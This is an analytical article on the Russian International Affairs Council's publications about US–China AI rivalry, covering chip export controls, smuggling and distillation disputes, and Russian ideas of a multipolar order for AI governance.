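# The Russian International Affairs Council on US–China AI rivalry and a multipolar technology order

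## What the council is and what it has published on AI

The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC, or РСМД in Russian) is a Moscow think tank that studies international relations and advises Russian ministries, companies and non-profit bodies on foreign policy. Since 2018 it has published a modest number of texts on artificial intelligence, many of them about the rivalry between the United States and China and how it affects Russia. Some of these texts are close to official Russian thinking, while others are one analyst's opinion published by the council. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of who runs and funds the council and how it publishes.

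### Founders, leaders and money

According to RIAC's *General Information* page, five founders set up the council under presidential decree No. 59-rp of 2 February 2010. They were the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Ministry of Education and Science, the Russian Academy of Sciences, the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs (which represents big business) and the news agency Interfax.

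RIAC is a membership organisation whose highest body is the General Meeting of its members. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov chairs the Board of Trustees. The membership list in RIAC's *Annual Report 2023* includes four deputy foreign ministers, two deputy finance ministers, the ambassadors to Washington and Beijing, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov, and Margarita Simonyan, who heads the state broadcaster RT. It also includes a large share of Russia's foreign-policy scholars, including directors of Academy institutes, university rectors, and specialists such as Alexei Arbatov on international security and Vasily Kashin on China.

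On 31 March 2026, the General Meeting elected Dmitri Trenin president of the council (RIAC, 2026). He replaced Igor Ivanov, Russia's foreign minister from 1998 to 2004, who had stepped down early at his own request. Trenin served in the Soviet and Russian army and later directed the Carnegie Moscow Center, the Russian office of an American think tank, from 2008 to 2022. RIAC's *Dmitriy Trenin* profile also lists him as academic supervisor of an institute for military economics and strategy at HSE University in Moscow.

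Ivan Timofeev is still Director General. Taisiya Zakharova's *Гендиректор РСМД* (2026), a news item published by the Russian site Vesti on 20 November 2026, gave him that title and also called him programme director of the Valdai Discussion Club, another Moscow forum for foreign-policy experts. Andrey Kortunov, whom foreign readers may know best, was Director General for the council's first twelve years, until 2023, and then Academic Director for two years. He no longer holds an executive post, and PIR Center's *Andrey Kortunov* page now describes him simply as a member. Older RIAC publications that name Ivanov as president and Kortunov as Academic Director are now out of date.

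RIAC lists four sources of income: a subsidy, membership dues, business activity and donations. The largest amount, 84.9 million roubles out of a total of about 90.5 million (some 94 percent), is evidently the subsidy. If it comes from the federal budget, as such subsidies to Russian non-profit bodies normally do, then the state provides nearly all of the council's income, and dues and donations alone could not keep it open for long.

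### How far the council is independent

The ministry and the council are open about their close ties. In January 2020 Lavrov told a council meeting that RIAC plays an important role in promoting Russian diplomacy and carrying out the country's foreign policy, according to TASS's *Lavrov hails Russian International Affairs Council as important think tank*. In the 2023 annual report he said that the council's experts get a feel for current diplomatic work, while the ministry's staff hear new ideas about world politics and the ministry attends to the council's recommendations. Before Trenin's election, two of the five people on RIAC's *Presidium* were serving officials, Peskov and Deputy Foreign Minister Andrey Rudenko.

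Foreign journalists tend to describe the council with a single adjective. Daily Excelsior's *New chief of Russia's premium think tank calls for positive balance*, an Indian press report of April 2026, calls it "Kremlin-backed" in the first line. Ukrainian officials are harsher. Ukraine's military intelligence service, GUR, lists the council in its sanctions database under *Non-Profit Partnership "Russian Council for International Affairs"*. The entry is good evidence of how one side in a war regards the council, but not that any particular Western government has sanctioned it.

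RIAC describes its key goal as both "unbiased analysis of world politics and international relations" and raising foreign audiences' trust in Russia. These aims can conflict, since an unbiased analyst will sometimes have to report things that lower that trust. The annual report also says the council's events are meant partly to promote Russia's approach to international problems, which is closer to diplomacy than to scholarship.

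Still, RIAC authors have some room to depart from the official line. *Russian-Chinese Relations Today*, a policy brief (Melnikova and Nechaeva 2024), advises against a rigid alliance with China and says that Moscow can hardly compete with Beijing in economic growth or volume of production. Neither point supports official rhetoric about an equal partnership. But the brief also blames Washington for Chinese-American hostility and treats Russia as the leader of resistance to a Western-centred order. RIAC authors thus disagree openly about how Russia should pursue its aims, but much less about whether those aims are right. A RIAC author's admission of a Russian weakness deserves more weight than criticism of American policy, which carries no risk for the author.

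Russian law also affects the texts themselves. In 2023 Anastasia Tolstukhina, who heads RIAC's technology policy programme, wrote a long report on the technology contest between the United States and China. In the council's online version, some footnotes have the notice "deleted due to a violation of Russian laws" in place of a link. The claims remain in the text, but readers can no longer go directly to the evidence for them.

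### Reports, briefs and reprints

RIAC publishes numbered reports, working papers and policy briefs. Its website also carries signed commentary, interviews, podcasts, speeches, and articles first published elsewhere, including some from the Valdai Discussion Club. The numbered series go through an editorial process. Karelov, Karlyuk and three colleagues wrote Working Paper 44, *Международные и социальные последствия использования технологий искусственного интеллекта* ("International and social consequences of the use of AI technologies", 2018). Ivanov was its editor-in-chief, and Timofeev and Tolstukhina were among its other editors.

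Even these texts, read strictly, do not state any council position. The 2024 policy brief has a notice that its opinions "reflect solely the personal views and analytical outlook of the author" and may not be RIAC's own, and Working Paper 44 has the same notice in Russian. Readers have to infer "RIAC's view" of the AI race from which authors the council chooses and how often they agree.

The council's labels do not always help readers judge whether a text represents its position. Under the reuse rules in RIAC's *Information for media*, a website that republishes a text must name the author and add the status "RIAC expert", so an opinion that the council disclaims on its own site appears elsewhere with the council's name attached. Trenin's page lists articles from as far back as 2014 and puts "President of the Russian International Affairs Council" beside every one, including "World War III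 has already begun", which is dated 16 July 2025, more than eight months before his election. A reader could easily mistake that article for a statement by a sitting RIAC president.

Reprints and guest articles are the weakest evidence of what the council thinks. In December 2025 RIAC posted an article that Foreign Minister Lavrov had written for African media to mark a Russia–Africa ministerial conference. It appeared in the same stream as interviews and workshop notices. The article is excellent evidence of what Lavrov wanted African readers to hear, but no RIAC researcher worked out its argument. Report 107, *Российская публичная дипломатия* by Burlinova, Tabak and Bozhko (2025), is stronger evidence of the council's views. It is a study of Russian non-profit bodies that work in public diplomacy. The council published it as a numbered report, with a named reviewer and two named editors,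 and so has some responsibility for any errors in it.

Texts from Valdai need similar care. Vedomosti's *Зачем экспертам и руководству России дискуссионный клуб «Валдай»* (2026), an article in a Russian business daily on the club's purpose, describes Valdai as bringing together the opinions of the authorities, of Russian and friendly foreign analysts, and of rare guests from the West. Timofeev has posts at both institutions, so some exchange between them is natural, and a Valdai paper on RIAC's site has already passed Valdai's selection. Tolstukhina's report falls in between. RIAC republished it, but Tolstukhina runs the council's own programme on the subject, so the report is a better guide to thinking inside RIAC than an outsider's article would be.

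### The main texts on AI

The list below gives RIAC's principal publications on AI and great-power competition. Entries from 2025 on come from RIAC's *Technology* page, and some of their dates are approximate.

- 2018: Working Paper 44, five essays on AI, including one on "AI nationalism", with a warning of a new arms race.
- 2023: Tolstukhina's report, which argues that American export controls slow China without stopping it.
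- 2023: "Practicing Digital Sovereignty in Russia and the PRC", an article by Elena Zinovieva and Bai Yajie.
- December 2023: "Rivalry of Technological Superpowers", a podcast with Vasily Kashin.
- 2024: Policy Brief 51, by Melnikova and Nechaeva, on Russia's policy towards China, with technology as one strand.
- Probably 2025: an article on multinational corporations and states competing to set the rules for AI.
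- 2026: Report 113, written with Gateway House, a research centre in Mumbai, and filed under technology.
- About April 2026: an article on the global consensus on AI breaking up into rival philosophies of regulation.
- 2026: Trenin's proposal that Russia and China form the core of a new kind of coalition.

The emphasis of RIAC's writing on AI changed between 2018 and 2026. In 2018 its authors were still explaining what machine learning is, and their worry was military AI that no treaty covers. By 2023 Tolstukhina was writing about chips, cloud computing and supply chains. The 2026 texts focus more on rules and alliances, and RIAC lists them near statements by government officials. Around April, for example, the article on AI regulation appeared close to a statement by Sergey Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister.

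### Chips, export controls and multipolarity

Most of the council's arguments about AI rest on the fact that very few companies can make the processors that advanced AI needs. Training a large AI model requires an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, many of them run at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first developed for video games, are good at this. D. R. Sheftelovich, a contributor to Working Paper 44, gave a comparison from 2011, when an Intel desktop processor of the time performed 120 billion operations a second and a Radeon graphics card reached a peak of 675 billion.

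Producing the most advanced of these chips takes a chain of specialised firms. One company designs the chip with software from a second, and a third manufactures it with machines from several more. Tolstukhina collected figures for most of the links. The American designer Nvidia had 88 percent of the world market for GPUs in the third quarter of 2022 and, by one estimate, almost 95 percent of the Chinese market. The three leading suppliers of chip-design software are all headquartered in the United States, as are Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, which make equipment for etching silicon, depositing thin layers on it and checking the result. The Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that print circuit patterns with ultraviolet light, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures chips to other firms' designs. These figures are several years old, but they show that each link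 is in the United States or in a place that cooperates with it, a pattern that American policy set out to use.

Export controls are government rules that ban the sale abroad of certain goods, software or know-how, or allow it only under a licence. A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to a Chinese customer must apply for a licence, which officials can refuse. American controls also reach foreign sellers because, according to Tolstukhina, high-tech products all over the world rely on American intellectual property, components, equipment and software. Coordination with the Netherlands and Japan extends this reach. Two other terms recur in the council's texts. Decoupling is the deliberate cutting of trade, investment and research ties between two economies, either entirely or in chosen sectors. A techno-economic bloc is a group of countries, which may form after decoupling, that share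 suppliers and standards and limit their exchange with rival groups.

The idea of multipolarity comes from diplomacy and is much older than the dispute over chips. Melnikova and Nechaeva define it as a world order built on equality and mutual respect between sovereign centres of power, and they trace it in Russian foreign-policy doctrine to the mid-1990s. Russia and China signed a joint declaration on a multipolar world in 1997. The current official text is the Foreign Policy Concept, which Vladimir Putin approved by decree on 31 March 2023 (*Об утверждении Концепции внешней политики Российской Федерации*, 2023). The decree also repealed the 2016 concept. Russian officials and scholars use the word both for the world as they believe it already is and for the world they want, and it is often hard to tell which they mean. Melnikova and Nechaeva list it among the concepts that Russia still has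 to elaborate.

The looseness matters for AI. An order with several centres of power would seem to need several countries, or groups of countries, that can build advanced AI without another country's permission. Yet the council's own Tolstukhina calls China the "main and sole rival" of the United States in technology. On that view there are at most two poles, and Russia is not one of them.

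## The case that American export controls slow China but do not stop it

In her November 2023 report, Tolstukhina concludes that "sanctions slow down but do not stop China's technological progress." She argues that Washington wants to use export controls to gain time and pull away from China. In her account, the controls hurt Chinese companies now, but they also reduce American companies' revenue, which leaves less money for research, and they push Beijing to develop what it can no longer buy.

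Few supporters of the controls would dispute that they slow China without stopping it, since supporters also want to gain time. Supporters and critics disagree about how long the delay lasts and what the United States gives up to achieve it.

### The controls up to October 2023

The early measures hit single firms. In 2018 Washington banned the telecoms company ZTE from buying American components for seven years, then relented once ZTE had paid $1.3 billion and replaced its top managers. In 2019 it stopped sales of American components to Huawei, and in 2020 it extended the ban to foreign suppliers that use American technology. Under President Biden the controls widened to the whole Chinese chip industry. Tolstukhina lists these steps:

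- **August 2022.** The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China and Russia, including the Nvidia and AMD GPUs that AI developers use.
- **October 2022.** It tried to cut China off from the most advanced chips made anywhere with American equipment or technology, and from the tools to make its own. The thresholds were 16 or 14 nanometres (nm) or below for logic chips, 18 nm or less for DRAM (working memory), and 128 layers or more for NAND (storage).
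- **2023.** Japan and the Netherlands joined in. ASML had sold China none of its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced kind, since 2019. Japan now limited exports of 23 types of equipment, and Dutch controls reached some of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) models.
- **October 2023.** Washington banned the A800 and H800, two weaker GPUs that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers to stay within the 2022 rules.

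The nanometre figures are now mostly names for generations of manufacturing, and a smaller number means a newer and denser chip. In the Commerce Department's announcement, the October 2022 thresholds described factories, not exported chips as Tolstukhina writes. A supplier needed a licence to send equipment to a Chinese plant that made chips beyond those thresholds. Nvidia derived its Chinese models from the A100 and the H100, but Tolstukhina names the H200 in place of the H100. The H200 is a later and better chip, and its sale to China became a separate dispute in 2026.

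Foreign companies complied with the export controls partly because they had little choice. ASML depends on laser systems made in the United States, and TSMC earned about 60 percent of its revenue from American customers and 20 percent from mainland China.

### Layoffs and a new phone

Tolstukhina's evidence of harm comes from two companies. YMTC, a large maker of memory chips, could no longer build production lines with foreign components and began cutting jobs in January 2023. Biren, a chip designer, laid off workers and simplified its product to survive. The controls are the obvious cause but perhaps not the only one. She reports that 2022 was the worst year for processor sales in three decades, and chip companies were cutting back in many countries.

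As evidence that the controls have not stopped China, Tolstukhina cites Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone released in August 2023 with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. The phone showed that Chinese engineers could get past the 14 nm line without EUV machines, though it did not show that China could supply itself. SMIC had made its earlier 7 nm chips on ASML's DUV machines, and experts she cites put their price at roughly ten times that of TSMC's equivalent. The phone also contained memory chips from the South Korean firm SK Hynix, which the rules barred Huawei from buying.

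She forecasts that China will most likely supply its own equipment, components and software, at first of lower quality than Western products. She points to a Chinese lithography machine for 28 nm chips, due at the end of 2023, and to Chinese design software for chips at 14 nm and above. But China fell well short of its earlier target, which was to make 40 percent of its own chips by 2020. It reached 16 percent, and one consultancy she cites expected 33 percent by 2030 with the sanctions in place. She doesn't estimate how many years the controls will delay China, so the claim that they slow China but do not stop it is hard to disprove.

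### The chip industry's own numbers

Tolstukhina relies on a Boston Consulting Group study for the cost to American firms. In *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*, Varas and Varadarajan (2020) modelled 32 kinds of chip, looking at how much of the demand came from Chinese customers and whether those customers could buy elsewhere. They estimated that a complete ban on sales to China would cost American companies 18 percentage points of the world market and 37 percent of their revenue. Research spending would then fall by 30 to 60 percent, because chip companies pay for research out of sales. These cuts would weaken their products and reduce sales further.

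The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, commissioned the study. Its members sell to China and want to keep doing so. Boston Consulting Group takes sole responsibility for the analysis, and a paid study can still be right. Tolstukhina does not mention who commissioned it, and elsewhere she cites the association's appeals against further controls as if they came from a separate source.

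The forecast loss of 18 points of market share also assumed a complete ban, which never came. (Tolstukhina writes "18 percent", which would be a much smaller loss.) In the consultants' milder scenario, the restrictions of early 2020 stayed in place, and American firms lost 8 points of market share and 16 percent of revenue over three to five years. That would have taken their share from 48 percent in 2018 to 40 percent. Her own report puts it at 46.3 percent, citing the trade association's 2022 factbook. The two sources may count differently and the forecast period had not ended, but the early fall was small.

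Her other figures show how much revenue companies had at stake, not how much they lost. The equipment makers KLA, Applied Materials and Lam Research got about 30 percent of their revenue from China, and Nvidia got about a fifth. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, has since repeated the argument with its own model. Its *Decoupling Risks* (2025) also starts from a decoupling scenario and finds that lower revenue "could" reduce research.

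Better evidence comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which has no financial interest in chip sales. *Collateral Damage*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, reports the bank's research on American firms affected by the controls. These firms grew wary even of Chinese customers the controls did not cover, and they were not forming new relationships with companies in allied countries either. The findings support Tolstukhina on the direction of the effect but provide little evidence of its size.

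### Kovachich's doubts about Chinese money

Three months earlier, RIAC had published a similar argument by Leonid Kovachich, a journalist and China specialist. He writes that the controls seriously hamper China but also threaten the income of the world's leading chip companies, and that Washington will find it harder to balance these effects as China advances. Tolstukhina cites Kovachich for the claim that China lacks the equipment and software to mass-produce the most advanced chips, so the two articles are not fully independent.

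They disagree about what Beijing's spending can achieve. Tolstukhina calls competitive Chinese firms "only a question of time". Kovachich answers that China would have to build the whole chain of materials, machines and software, which no country has managed alone, and that heavy spending does not guarantee success. The state's "Big Fund" had gathered more than $30 billion without turning any start-up into a competitive chip company. Wuhan Hongxin, which received almost $20 billion from the fund and other backers, went bankrupt before it started production.

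Kovachich also pays more attention to gaps in the controls. After the first ban in 2019, Huawei's revenue still grew by 18 percent because Washington issued temporary permits and the company bought parts in third countries. Only the 2020 extension cut Huawei off from advanced chips and forced it to sell its Honor phone business. In Kovachich's account, patchy controls give companies the motive and the means to get around them, a point that looks stronger now than it did in 2023.

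Two of his claims have held up less well. He writes that chip companies around the world "are losing" 15 to 40 percent of their revenue. His note for that range cites a Lawfare article and two news items from October 2022, which cover only forecasts for single firms: Applied Materials' lower sales forecast and what Lam Research "could lose". He also expected a shortage of computing power to hold back Chinese AI, reasoning that a model like ChatGPT needed some 30,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips and no Chinese company had that many. By early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that could compete with American ones.

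### The American lead in computing power

Chris Miller of Tufts University accepts that last point and makes the best case for the controls, based on hardware, in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). Miller, whom Tolstukhina quotes on Huawei's ability to innovate, argues that without the controls SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and, with state money, probably bought many more. It would then have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC, and its rivals, expecting low prices, would have invested less.

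Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, far fewer than China had obtained from abroad. In 2024 China reportedly imported about a million cut-down Nvidia chips legally, and by that year a shell company had obtained more than two million chips from TSMC for Huawei in breach of the rules. Outside China, Miller found one announced deal for Huawei's AI chips, for 3,000 of them in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government withdrew the announcement. Lutnick's department runs the controls, so his figure, like the chip industry's, deserves some suspicion. Even if it is several times too low, the gap remains large.

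Miller's view of AI models is close to Tolstukhina's. Asked whether the chip shortage had held back Chinese models, he answers "not really". The shortage may have made the models harder to offer to many users at once, since DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after R1 came out. But up to 80 percent of the AI chips in China reportedly stood idle, which suggests that bad management wasted some of the country's supply. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, is closer still to her view. It credits DeepSeek's results to better use of memory and to synthetic data (training text that other models generate), and treats both DeepSeek and the Mate 60 Pro as normal market responses to a policy that misunderstands the technology.

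The controls on chipmaking machines kept Chinese chip production low, while the controls on finished chips did much less to hold back Chinese AI models. Tolstukhina treats the two as one policy and misses this difference.

### What happened when Washington relaxed the rules

The United States has both tightened and loosened its export controls since 2023. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Later that year, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and in January 2026 the government began reviewing applications case by case. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security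 adviser, called the decision "nuts".

In July more Chinese buyers had American licences for Nvidia's H200 chips, but deliveries were negligible, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. This was partly because Beijing required its own import licences and approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, judged that this was too late for Nvidia because Chinese-made chips had cornered the market. In the quarter to 25 October Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Nvidia then stopped shipping them, and Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and did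 not say whether the halt was permanent.

When Beijing was offered better chips than Chinese industry could make in quantity, it rationed them. This is the closest thing to a test of Tolstukhina's forecast, and it mostly supports her. It also weakens her argument about cost, because Beijing's rationing accounts for some of Nvidia's lost revenue.

It is less clear whether the controls caused this preference for Chinese chips. Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 programme in 2015, three years before the ban on ZTE. Varas and Varadarajan expected that programme alone to raise Chinese self-sufficiency from 14 percent to between 25 and 40 percent by 2025. The controls probably sped up an existing policy.

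Chinese firms' dominance of their home market also does not show that they make enough chips. If the government limits imports, domestic firms can dominate sales even while their customers go short. Congress is working on the MATCH Act, which would ban all exports to China of ASML's immersion DUV machines, the best of the older type. Lawmakers would have little reason to ban these machines if Chinese plants could already do without them, three years after Tolstukhina's 28 nm machine was due.

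The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, tightens the controls again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main changes:

- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H200 scores about 15,800 on this scale, so the limit is around 760 of them.
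- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for American-owned users.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a design from an unapproved customer falls outside the controls.
- Most of the AI Diffusion Rule, unenforced since May 2025, is formally gone.

The first change closes a gap that Tolstukhina noticed three years earlier, in 2023. She wrote then that the White House was considering restricting the cloud services that Chinese companies rented to make up for missing chips.

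### Borrowed answers and smuggled chips

The strongest public models at the end of 2026 are American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models are some months behind, but they lead among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two kinds of leakage make this gap hard to interpret, although it looks like good evidence for Tolstukhina's view.

One method is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This costs far less than reaching the same ability from scratch. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI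 and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official calls it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people who know the Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

If the official is right, Chinese laboratories are benefiting indirectly from American computing power by learning from American models. Their closeness to the frontier would then be weak evidence of whether the chip controls work, and they would find it much harder to overtake those models.

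Chips also get past the controls physically, through smuggling. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that he also maintained Nvidia had complied with the controls. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

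Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Chris McGuire (2026) describes its rise in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, drawing on reporting by *The New York Times*. In November 2023, weeks after Washington had blocked AI chip sales to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere, a new Singaporean owner took over Megaspeed. Four days later, the company became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash and later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, with Alibaba as its main customer. A primary supplier was Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that Kovachich had cited in 2023 as a firm the controls were hurting. Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and investigators have not yet established whether it was.

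An unknown number of smuggled chips got past the controls, which counts against them as a barrier. But companies do not take such risks for goods they can get at home, so the more smuggling investigators find, the weaker the case that China no longer needs American chips.

### What would settle the dispute

The most useful missing figure is the number of restricted chips that reached China. McGuire writes that Huang "could not, or would not" give senators that information, and wants investigators to trace the shipments through Nvidia and its customers. If millions of chips got through, Chinese developers built much of their success on American hardware, and nobody has yet seen what properly enforced controls would do. If few did, Tolstukhina's argument is stronger, because Chinese engineers came within months of the frontier with far less computing power.

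Her forecast of self-reliance can also be tested. It would hold up if a Chinese factory used Chinese lithography machines to produce advanced chips in large numbers at an affordable price. Another phone with an expensive processor made on Dutch machines would not be enough. If American companies tried to block distillation and Chinese models then fell further behind, the agencies' explanation would look right.

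The disagreement is partly about the future of AI. In a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article discussed by Brookings, Sullivan and Tal Feldman argue that views on chip controls depend largely on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence or nearing a plateau. If it is accelerating, a delay of two or three years could be worth almost any loss of sales. Tolstukhina expects the outcome of the contest to become clear only in 10 or 15 years, and over that period a lost market and a new Chinese competitor matter much more.

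## A race between two powers or a multipolar technology order

Tolstukhina describes a contest between only two powers, the United States and China, and expects it to last another 10 or 15 years. Other RIAC authors who measure national strength in AI name the same two countries, although they work within a doctrine of several centres of power. The council's authors discuss a wider group of powers mainly when they write about who sets the rules for AI rather than who can build it.

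### Karelov's arms race

Working Paper 44, the council's 2018 collection, contains the bleakest account of the race. S. V. Karelov, who wrote its chapter on geopolitics, found two trends in the twenty or so national AI strategies that governments had published by August of that year. The first is "AI nationalism", a term he takes from an essay by Ian Hogarth, which means putting a country's own economic and military interests ahead of open research and the free movement of talent. The second is "AI nationalisation", in which the state pools resources with companies, which can remain privately owned, to gain an advantage abroad, as China does under its policy of military-civil fusion.

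Karelov attributes the race to what politicians and generals expect of AI. They think it will raise productivity in almost every industry, as electricity did, and produce new kinds of weapons and command systems. Some also hope it will get round nuclear deterrence. Karelov acknowledges that these are extrapolations and do not describe what AI could do in 2018. But he thinks the race would continue for a long time even if the technology disappointed, because arms races sustain themselves. He expects "AI neocolonialism" between the countries leading the race and everyone else. He thinks the race could end in a great war or in a strong AI that disposes of both sides, and considers war much more likely.

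Karelov's case that the United States and China were already "neck and neck" is weaker. He reproduces an Oxford index that averages each country's shares of hardware, data, research and commercial activity, and gives the United States 33 points and China 17. But he prefers the finding of a US congressional commission, which listed AI among the technologies where the two were roughly level. He defends this choice by pointing to Chinese military planning, which gave high priority to autonomous systems and "intelligent" weapons and included using AI in surprise attacks on a stronger enemy's weak points. Since these are all intentions, they are poor evidence of how far China had got.

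He also reports that many experts expected China to win within a decade, because machine learning needs data and China had collected four times as much as the United States.

Konstantin Matveenkov returned to the question in June 2022, in a RIAC article on whether China will lead the world in AI by 2030. That date comes from China's own development plan. Under the plan, according to another RIAC article, Chinese AI was to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, take the lead in some areas by 2025 and make China the main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

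Tolstukhina relies on Matveenkov for much of what she writes about AI. According to figures she takes from him, China generated 7.6 zettabytes (trillion gigabytes) of data in 2018 and the United States 6.9, with forecasts of 48.6 and 30.6 for 2025. China's lead in 2018 was therefore about 10%, while Karelov put it at fourfold for the same year, presumably because the two were counting different things. Like Matveenkov, she rates American data as better structured and more varied because Western platforms have users in many countries. She also cites him in writing that China "has a chance" to lead AI research in the coming years if current trends hold.

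The argument from data looks weaker now, because computing power has turned out to be scarcer than data. That is why the two governments, and the smugglers, have concentrated on chips. Beijing can reasonably say it met the 2025 goal, since China leads in open-weight models. But the best public models are still American, and Karelov's decade ends in 2028.

### American and Chinese strengths

Tolstukhina's own comparison covers high technology as a whole:

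| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending, 2022 | $679 billion | $463 billion, up from $106 billion in 2010 |
| People | 77 percent of foreign graduates from 2000 to 2015 stayed | More science and engineering graduates than any other country, and a large skilled factory workforce |
| Production | Strong in design, short of factories and of 70,000 to 90,000 chip workers | Unmatched manufacturing capacity and up to 90 percent of rare-earth output |
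| State support | $52 billion in chip subsidies under a 2022 law, after decades of a light touch | Long-standing subsidies, tax breaks and administrative privileges |
| Partners | The EU, Japan, South Korea and others | Mostly relies on itself |

She treats the last Chinese entry as both a handicap and an advantage, because a country without partners has to build up its technological sovereignty. Some of her other evidence is also mixed. China leads in 37 of 44 fields of research by one Australian count, but the American experts she cites consider most Chinese innovation imitative.

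Much of this is only loosely related to AI. Rare earths and skilled assembly workers are important for making phones, batteries and drones, but a laboratory can train a language model without either if it can buy the chips. The comparison is better evidence of which country will have the stronger industry in 2035 than of which will have the better models next year.

Tolstukhina concludes that it is "too early" to say who will win. That was a fair conclusion in 2023 and still is, though one of her reasons is out of date. She wrote that scientists had not developed AI "comparable with or even close to" the human intellect, and few people would say that without qualification now.

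### Two blocs or one tangled economy

Tolstukhina writes in her introduction that the outlines of techno-economic blocs are becoming clearer, but in her forecast she doubts that the world will divide rigidly into two of them. These views are consistent if the blocs are real but porous, and her best evidence that they are porous concerns the American side.

In March 2022 President Biden proposed Chip 4, a chip alliance of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A year later its officials had met once, online, and had put off discussing export controls. The members compete with each other, and Samsung worries that its designs could end up with TSMC or Intel. They also need China. Mainland China and Hong Kong buy about 60 percent of South Korea's chip exports, and Samsung makes up to 40 percent of one kind of memory chip on the mainland. Apple and its assembler Foxconn have been moving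 some production to India, but one analyst points out that Foxconn's suppliers are not following.

Her main statistic is US–China trade, which reached a record $690 billion in 2022. By 2024, trade in goods had fallen to about $582 billion, according to the US Census Bureau, and the tariffs of 2025 cut it much further. This decline weakens the evidence for her forecast, but total trade was never a good measure of technological blocs because it doesn't distinguish soya beans from processors.

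The use of Chinese models in America is a more direct test of Tolstukhina's forecast. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported, with disapproval, that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. Companies in a sealed bloc would not build their products on the rival bloc's software. Her forecast fits hardware less well, because advanced American chips now reach China legally only when both governments agree. But she also expected something like this, since her second forecast is that most commercial sectors will stay open while a few critical industries fragment.

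Even if she is right about all of it, two economies that are too entangled to separate don't make a multipolar order. She expects production to move to India, Vietnam and other countries over the next ten or twenty years, but she also expects those countries to keep needing Chinese components, and an assembly plant gives a country little say over technology.

### Who writes the rules

In an article on RIAC's site, Arevik Martirosyan (2025), a researcher at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, makes the council's case that corporations compete with states. She argues that a few multinationals hold so much of the infrastructure that their decisions in effect set the rules for everyone. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft control more than two-thirds of the world market for cloud services and data storage, and Nvidia dominates GPUs. All four companies are American, so counting them as centres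 of power does not add another country to the race.

Martirosyan hopes for more from the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI governance, both limited to civilian uses. She sees three ways this could go:

- Governments move from exchanging positions to agreeing on minimum binding requirements.
- Each centre of power keeps its own model, but they agree on voluntary standards that make the models compatible. She calls this "soft polycentricity".
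- Separate zones form, each with its own mandatory requirements, and the UN only keeps them talking.

In one passage she calls soft polycentricity a risk, and in another a possible "stable state". By July 2026 it had become her central concept. *Artificial Intelligence Governance at the Global Level* (Martirosyan and Karaseva, 2026), a presentation to a UN telecommunications conference in Geneva, defines it as many centres of rule-making that hold practical authority through non-binding instruments, with no binding hierarchy above them. This form of multipolarity already exists, but only because a centre can count as a pole without binding powers.

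In an RIAC article written after a February 2026 summit in New Delhi, Anton Tamarovich (2026), who heads a laboratory on AI trends at HSE University, distinguishes three rival regulatory philosophies. The United States regulates as little as possible, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit, "We categorically reject global AI governance." The European Union grades its legal duties by the risk a system poses. A third group, which includes Singapore and China, prefers voluntary frameworks and quick deployment, although China adds strict political oversight. India may be a fourth case because it deploys AI first and settles the rules as it goes. Tamarovich finds Russia's approach close to India's.

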